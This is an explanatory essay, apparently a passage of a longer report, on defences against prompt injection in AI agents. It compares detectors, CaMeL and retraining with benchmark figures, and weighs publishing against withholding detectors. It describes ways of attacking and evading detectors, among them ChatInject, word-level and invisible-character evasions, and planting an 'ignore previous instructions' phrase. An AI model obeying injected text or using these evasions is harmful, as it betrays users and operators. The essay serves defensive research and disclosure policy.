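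A combination of detectors is likely to be strongest when each checks something different. Two classifiers that check the same document can both miss the same politely paraphrased injection. If the operator replaces one with a model that only compares the agent's proposed action with the user's request, without seeing the document, like the best detector in Google's tests, the attacker must write an injection that looks harmless and also requests an action the user might plausibly want. The operator can make such an injection even harder to find by not revealing which detector blocked an attempt.

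### Limiting what the target model can do

A missed injection matters less if the target model has little power to act on it. CaMeL, a design for AI agents, divides the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan for the whole task as a short program. The other extracts information from the untrusted text but has no access to tools. If a user asks the agent to email some meeting notes to a colleague, an injection in the notes cannot add a step that sends them to anyone else, because the plan was complete before any model opened them. An attacker could still try to corrupt information that the plan uses, for example by planting a false email address where the agent will look for the colleague's address.

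In tests by He and colleagues, five static attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B an average of 33.3% of the time without a defence and 1.7% with CaMeL. When nobody was attacking it, the agent finished 57.7% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 61.9% without. CaMeL's fixed plan suits some tasks badly. If a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list in an email, the agent can't know the steps until it has read the email, but CaMeL is built to keep such instructions out of the plan.

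### What the defences cost users

A detector that blocks injections can also keep the agent from finishing the user's task. He et al. ran PromptGuard, Meta's detector, in front of Qwen3-4B during an attack called ChatInject, which imitates the markers that separate turns in a chat. The detector cut the attack's success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks, about half the 31.90% it finished with no defence. PromptGuard stopped the attack by discarding everything the tool had returned, including the information the agent needed.

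The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the five static attacks. The last row is for the agent that He and colleagues retrained with their full method, which has no separate detector.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
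| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| Retrained agent | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

The retrained agent did best on all three measures because it could ignore an injection and still use the text around it. But He et al. were testing their own method against its rivals, and none of these attacks adapted to the defence. Retraining can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. When He et al. trained Llama-3.1-8B by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 40.2% to 15.5%.

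How much a detector interferes with ordinary tasks also depends on the model it protects. In the same tests, when there was no attack, PIGuard did not reduce the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B finished, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share from 40.2% to 35.1%. Some defences are also slow. DataSentinel increased the average time on AgentDojo's office tasks from 4.4 to 43.8 seconds.

If a defense discards a whole document whenever its detector flags a sentence, an attacker can keep an agent from reading that document by adding a familiar injection phrase that the detector is sure to flag. The attacker doesn't need to evade the detector or manipulate the target model.

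## Open or closed detectors: what secrecy gains and what it costs

Keeping a detector secret can slow down an attacker who wants to evade it. It doesn't stop an attacker who only wants a document discarded, because any useful detector flags the best-known injection phrases, and the attacker can add one to the document without knowing anything else about the detector. Secrecy also keeps customers and researchers from finding out how well the detector works, so a developer deciding whether to publish has to weigh the value of that information against the help publication would give attackers.

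### Withheld and unreadable detectors

People call a detector opaque in two different senses. Its developer may withhold its workings, or the workings may be numbers that nobody can interpret even when they are public. Either can be true without the other:

| | People can read the workings | Nobody can read the workings |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Vigil's search patterns | Prompt Guard 2's weights |
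| Withheld | A company's private phrase list | Azure Prompt Shield's classifier |

A closed product can still give reasons for its verdicts. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025), a comparison of commercial and open tools, notes that the vendor of the closed Calypso AI Moderator emphasises "explainable detections". Explaining one verdict leaves the rest of the detector's rules hidden, but it can help an attacker. If the explanation named the decisive words, the attacker would no longer have to find them by deleting one word at a time. An operator can show explanations only to its own staff and give outsiders a bare refusal, but this fails if the attacker has an account with the same vendor.

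A trained classifier has no readable list of phrases for an attacker to copy. That protects it very little once its weights are public, because an attacker can test rewordings in private until one passes.

The operator finds it harder to make up for the missing explanation. PIGuard scored a harmless password notice at 1.00 without an explanation. An operator who has the weights can delete words until the score drops to find out which ones mattered, but still can't tell whether the next notice will pass. If a search pattern had blocked the notice, the operator could read and correct it. Correcting a classifier takes new training examples, which may fix only very similar texts, as Shire and Kim found when they retrained theirs.

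An operator using a detector that is both withheld and unreadable has even fewer options. They can submit variations of the blocked text and complain to the vendor, but they can't search the training data for similar texts or retrain the detector themselves.

### What withholding gains

Without a detector's weights, an attacker has to test rewordings on a service that the vendor runs and can monitor. The vendor can also update that service for every customer at once without revealing what changed.

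The protection that secrecy adds is hard to measure. The clearest evidence comes from the attack on MELON by Nasr and colleagues. MELON still gave some protection against an automated search that didn't use knowledge of its design, but attackers who knew the design could overcome most of that protection.

Hackett and colleagues attacked both open and closed detectors, but they assumed that the attacker could query the closed one without limits, which removes most of the advantages of withholding it. Their eight word-level methods got an average of 62.9% of injections past Microsoft's closed Azure Prompt Shield. That figure includes injections that Azure missed even when they were unaltered. Of those it had caught, the methods got roughly 37% past it. Against the open detectors, the average success rate ranged from 2.8% for the first Prompt Guard to 95.2% for Protect AI's first classifier.

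Prompt Guard's 2.8% is less impressive than it looks because these tests contained only attacks. A detector that flagged almost everything would have done well, and the first Prompt Guard was prone to false positives. Still, results varied widely among open detectors, which suggests that when an attacker has unlimited queries, how a detector is built matters more than whether its weights are public.

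### When disclosure helps defenders more

Programmers often say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warns that loose lips sink ships. The law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the two in a 2004 article. According to a summary, Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his model asks how much disclosure would help attackers, by revealing weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. It also asks how much it would help defenders, by teaching them how to fix a weakness and alerting more of them to it. The answers give four cases:

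| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

Under the model, openness is better in the open-source case and secrecy is better in the military one. The choice is harder when disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders, and defenders may then do best to share information only among themselves.

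Different parts of a detector fit different cases. Everyone already knows that detectors flag "ignore previous instructions", so publishing it changes nothing. The names of an operator's decoy tools belong in the military case, since they are useless to other defenders and an attacker who knew them would avoid them. Publishing the weights helps both attackers, who can practise evading the detector, and operators, who can test and retrain it. False-positive rates on different kinds of document come closest to the open-source case, because customers can learn a great deal from them while attackers learn very little about how to word an injection.

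Swire's model also explains why secrecy tends to work better for armies than for software. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who learns where it is will walk around it. Secrecy therefore protects best when attackers can't try repeatedly, learn little from each attempt and can't share what they learn.

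The security specialist Dave Aitel and Swire disagreed on a security mailing list about whether attackers can try repeatedly. In *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), Aitel objects that anyone can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replies that this isn't true of a program on someone else's system. Aitel's point holds for a detector that the attacker has downloaded, and Swire's for one that only the target can use. A commercial service falls in between, because an attacker can often practise on their own account but not on the target's exact set-up.

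Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an attacker may pass many times without noticing. A detector that openly refuses a user's prompt works like the pit. One that screens web pages for an AI assistant is closer to the camera, since someone who plants an instruction on a page rarely learns whether the detector flagged it. Secrecy should therefore protect better against indirect injection than direct injection, as long as the attacker can't test attacks on the same detector elsewhere.

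Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web followed a few templates, so attackers evidently share wordings. An evasion that one person discovers could spread in the same way, and the detector's vendor could then collect examples for retraining more easily.

Swire suggests that defenders move the pits between attacks, so that what earlier attackers learned is useless to later ones. For a detector, this would mean changing it often. But a change only helps if it affects the attack in question, and injections written to look like routine business have got past detectors of several designs.

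*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) criticises the model for making it sound too easy to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low makes bad decisions, for example by assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard. The experiments with Jev show how wrong such a guess could be, since the searches that flipped its answers took only minutes.

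How much disclosure helps defenders also depends on circumstances. The open-source argument assumes that disclosure leads to a better defence and that others adopt the improvement. The case of Prompt Guard partly supports this assumption. Robust Intelligence's work with the public weights prompted Meta to start on a fix, but people kept downloading the flawed version long after its successor appeared.

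According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many outside users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and no authority that can make them install a fix. All three conditions hold for an open detector. A hosted service also has many users, but its vendor can fix it centrally without informing anyone. This removes a major reason to publish how the detector works, although customers still need a way to know whether the fix succeeded.

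### What customers cannot check

Palit and Woods tried to find out how well the available products worked. By August 2024, they had found 13 tools for protecting language models, nine of them closed and four open. They could evaluate only seven because most closed-source vendors did not take part. They downloaded all four open tools, but their results cover only three closed ones: Lakera Guard, Azure Prompt Shield and Calypso AI Moderator. (Their discussion of limitations counts four closed tools, which doesn't match the results.)

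Only four of the nine closed-source vendors offered free trials. Lakera gave Palit and Woods free access, which they took as a sign of openness to outside scrutiny. Some closed products, including Azure Prompt Shield, lacked technical documentation, so the researchers relied on press releases to work out what the products did.

A vendor might ignore a request from two university researchers for many reasons, so silence doesn't show that its product is weak, but it does leave customers dependent on the vendor's own claims.

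The benchmark had 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 benign. Palit and Woods wrote some by hand and generated others with attack programs. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, so the results don't measure prompt-injection detection alone. The table shows results for prompts submitted without the application's instructions. The baseline was GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted to label each text. All recall figures except Lakera Guard's were calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates.

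| Tool | Access | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge | Closed | 84.8% | 93.9% | 43.8% |
| Rebuff | Open | 71.4% | 83.9% | 68.0% |
| Lakera Guard | Closed | 60.8% | 50.1% | 5.7% |
| LangKit similarity scanner | Open | 38.4% | 21.9% | 9.9% |
| LangKit canary scanner | Open | 34.2% | 13.2% | 0% |

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that a tool labels correctly. Malicious prompts made up 75.8% of the total, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 75.8%, higher than any of the seven products. Rebuff scored higher than Lakera Guard even though Rebuff flagged more than two thirds of the benign prompts. A customer who saw only each vendor's accuracy figure could easily buy the worse product.

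Lakera Guard did much better on a public dataset from deepset, with recall of 70.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.7%. Palit and Woods suggest that this dataset contains simpler attacks and that many of the tools may have been trained on it. A customer can't check whether a tool was trained on the test data if the vendor doesn't disclose its training data, but Liu identified such an overlap for PIGuard, an open detector.

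The study can't show which product would work best in practice. It used 121 benign prompts, so Lakera Guard's 5.7% false-positive rate represents seven false alarms, and a test of this size can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. Palit and Woods also acknowledge that attacks inspired by researchers' work may not resemble the ones real attackers use.

A closed product may also have changed since it was tested. Palit and Woods propose repeating the benchmark to see whether closed tools improve over time, possibly by training on prompts that users submit. If a vendor trains on those prompts, a researcher who tests its product also gives it the benchmark prompts to train on, and a later improvement may not carry over to other attacks.

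Publishing a detector did not guarantee that it was usable. Some of the open tools had outdated documentation and obsolete code. Rebuff averaged 29 seconds per prompt, and when the researchers included the application's instructions, it took several minutes and timed out. Because Rebuff was open, anyone considering it could find these problems without asking for permission.

Closed detectors also make false alarms harder for the people affected to challenge. If an employer's filter discards a CV because it contains a sentence about computer security, the candidate may never know, and the employer may be unable to explain the decision. Swire calls the wider benefit of openness an "accountability effect", which includes letting outsiders verify that a system complies with the law.

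### Why companies publish or withhold

Chennabasappa and colleagues write that Meta released LlamaFirewall, the security framework that includes Prompt Guard 2, because proprietary systems build fixed safeguards into the service that runs a model, which leaves customers little opportunity to inspect, audit or adapt them. With LlamaFirewall, anyone who can write a regular expression or a prompt can add a scanner.

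Meta compares LlamaFirewall with Snort, YARA and Sigma, established security tools whose users write and exchange rules, and hopes that developers will likewise share detectors and respond to new attacks together. Sigma also illustrates the risk of publication, since Uetz and colleagues found ways around many of its public rules. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products, so it shares some of this risk.

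Meta keeps its test of Prompt Guard 2's recall private, so nobody outside the company can repeat it. But keeping a test private can prevent developers from training on it. The detector's weights are public, so outsiders can still run it on their own texts. Chester and others did this and found weaknesses that Meta's test had not revealed.

Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Google's Model Armor are closed services. According to Hackett and colleagues, Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label, so attackers don't get the scores that would make it easier to search for evasions. But a company can have other reasons for secrecy. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire separates a company's security motive from its competitive motive. A vendor may keep its weights secret so that rivals can't copy them, or publish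 a tool to attract developers to its other products.

An outsider therefore can't conclude that secrecy makes customers safer just because a vendor chose it. Swire also warns that companies' incentives may lead them to disclose much more or less than would be best for society. When a detector misses an attack or wrongly blocks a document, the customer suffers much of the harm, so the vendor may have too little reason to let others look for problems.

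Nasr and colleagues want developers to test defences against adaptive attackers as strong as those in their own study. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences they tested, although the papers introducing most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A vendor could run such tests without publishing its detector. But DataSentinel's developers tested adaptive attacks, and outsiders still defeated it with wordings the developers had not tried. The outsiders could show this because they had both the paper and the detection model.

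### Between open and closed

A developer can publish a detector's method and withhold its weights. In its study of attacks on Gemini, Google described several detectors and how well they resisted attack, but did not release Gemini. Readers can then look for flaws in the reasoning but can't repeat the measurements.

Publishing a detector also reveals its flaws to attackers. DataSentinel's weakness to conditional injections followed from its basic design, so an attacker could have worked it out from a description. Attackers learn less from a description of a classifier, because its mistakes depend on training that they can't reproduce exactly. Withholding the weights should therefore protect a classifier more than a detector whose main weakness is in its logic.

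Another option is to give vetted testers access to detectors. Alongside Prompt Guard 2, Meta announced the Llama Defenders Program for selected partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Unveils New Advances in AI Security and Privacy Protection* reports that partners get a mix of open, early-access and closed tools, though the program isn't specifically about prompt-injection detectors. For closed products, Palit and Woods suggest working with an organisation influential enough to bring vendors together, such as MITRE, which already evaluates security products.

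A vendor could give outside testers more access than its customers have, for example by showing them scores while customers see only labels. The testers could then search more thoroughly than most attackers and publish the detector's recall at a fixed false-positive rate without publishing the detector. But vendors who choose their own testers may avoid the most critical ones, and a small group can miss attacks that a crowd would find, as the competition run by Nasr and colleagues showed.

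Microsoft and its partners involved more people by running an email challenge. Participants could read how a version of Prompt Shield worked and attack it, but they didn't receive its weights. A public challenge like this exposes a closed detector to many attackers for a limited time without endangering real users, but participants may keep their successful injections and try them elsewhere.

Some closed detectors, including Lakera Guard and Calypso AI Moderator, are available both as online services and as software that customers run on their own computers. Customers who run the software themselves don't have to send confidential documents to the vendor, but the vendor may no longer see suspicious series of tests. An attacker with a copy could practise evading the detector privately, even without being able to read its weights.

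A developer could also delay publication, releasing a detector's weights only after customers have moved to its successor. Researchers could eventually check old claims, and current customers would have some protection in the meantime. But attackers could use the retired version as a surrogate, particularly if the successor had the same tokenizer and much of the same training data. The transfer experiments by Hackett and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues compared different detectors, so they don't show how well evasions would carry over between versions of one product.

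### Private notice and published attacks

Researchers who find an evasion must also decide whether and how to disclose it. Hackett and colleagues first told affected parties about their techniques in February 2024 and made the final disclosures in April 2025, the month they published. All the parties agreed to publication.

Private notice is most useful when the vendor can fix the problem before attackers learn of it. If an attack hides text in invisible characters, for example, a vendor can remove those characters before scoring the text. One such attack in the study had an average success rate of 100% across the detectors. Attacks that replace words with synonyms have no equally simple fix, so another year's notice might make little difference.

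Evidence from ordinary software suggests how early publication affects attacks. Researchers on a London School of Economics blog analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. When someone disclosed a flaw to everyone at once, attacks spread faster and more of them got through than when vendors were told first. But the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. Attacks on a detector are less certain to end sooner, since its developers may have no complete fix to distribute.

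The security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox makes a stronger case against publication, which Miessler (2025) responds to in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*. She argues that professional testers endanger clients by publishing injections, because nobody can fully patch a model against them. Even if a developer blocks 50,000 published injections, attackers can pick one and vary it until something works.

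Miessler compares this with earlier objections to Metasploit, a public toolkit for attacking software. He argues that capable attackers already know how to generate and combine injections automatically, while defenders need to know what attacks look like. In his view, a defence that stops 50% to 90% of attacks still reduces risk substantially. He adds that the testers he knows publish general techniques but withhold injections that worked on particular clients.

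His evidence is thin, consisting largely of his own professional experience and research by an AI system he built, whose results he describes as mixed. Google's search of the public web gives his position some independent support because it found little use of published data-theft prompts. However, the search would have missed the reworded injections that worry Cox.

A published injection can help attackers, but it may also improve the defence, because developers can add it to a detector's training data. A detector's published weights, however, help attackers find new injections that the developer hasn't seen.

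Keeping working injections private limits what unskilled attackers can copy, but skilled ones can often reconstruct them. Hackett and colleagues illustrated their character methods with the word "Hello". They also named the open-source program behind their word-level methods and the public datasets they used. This lets other researchers check the results, but it also gives attackers most of what they need to repeat them.
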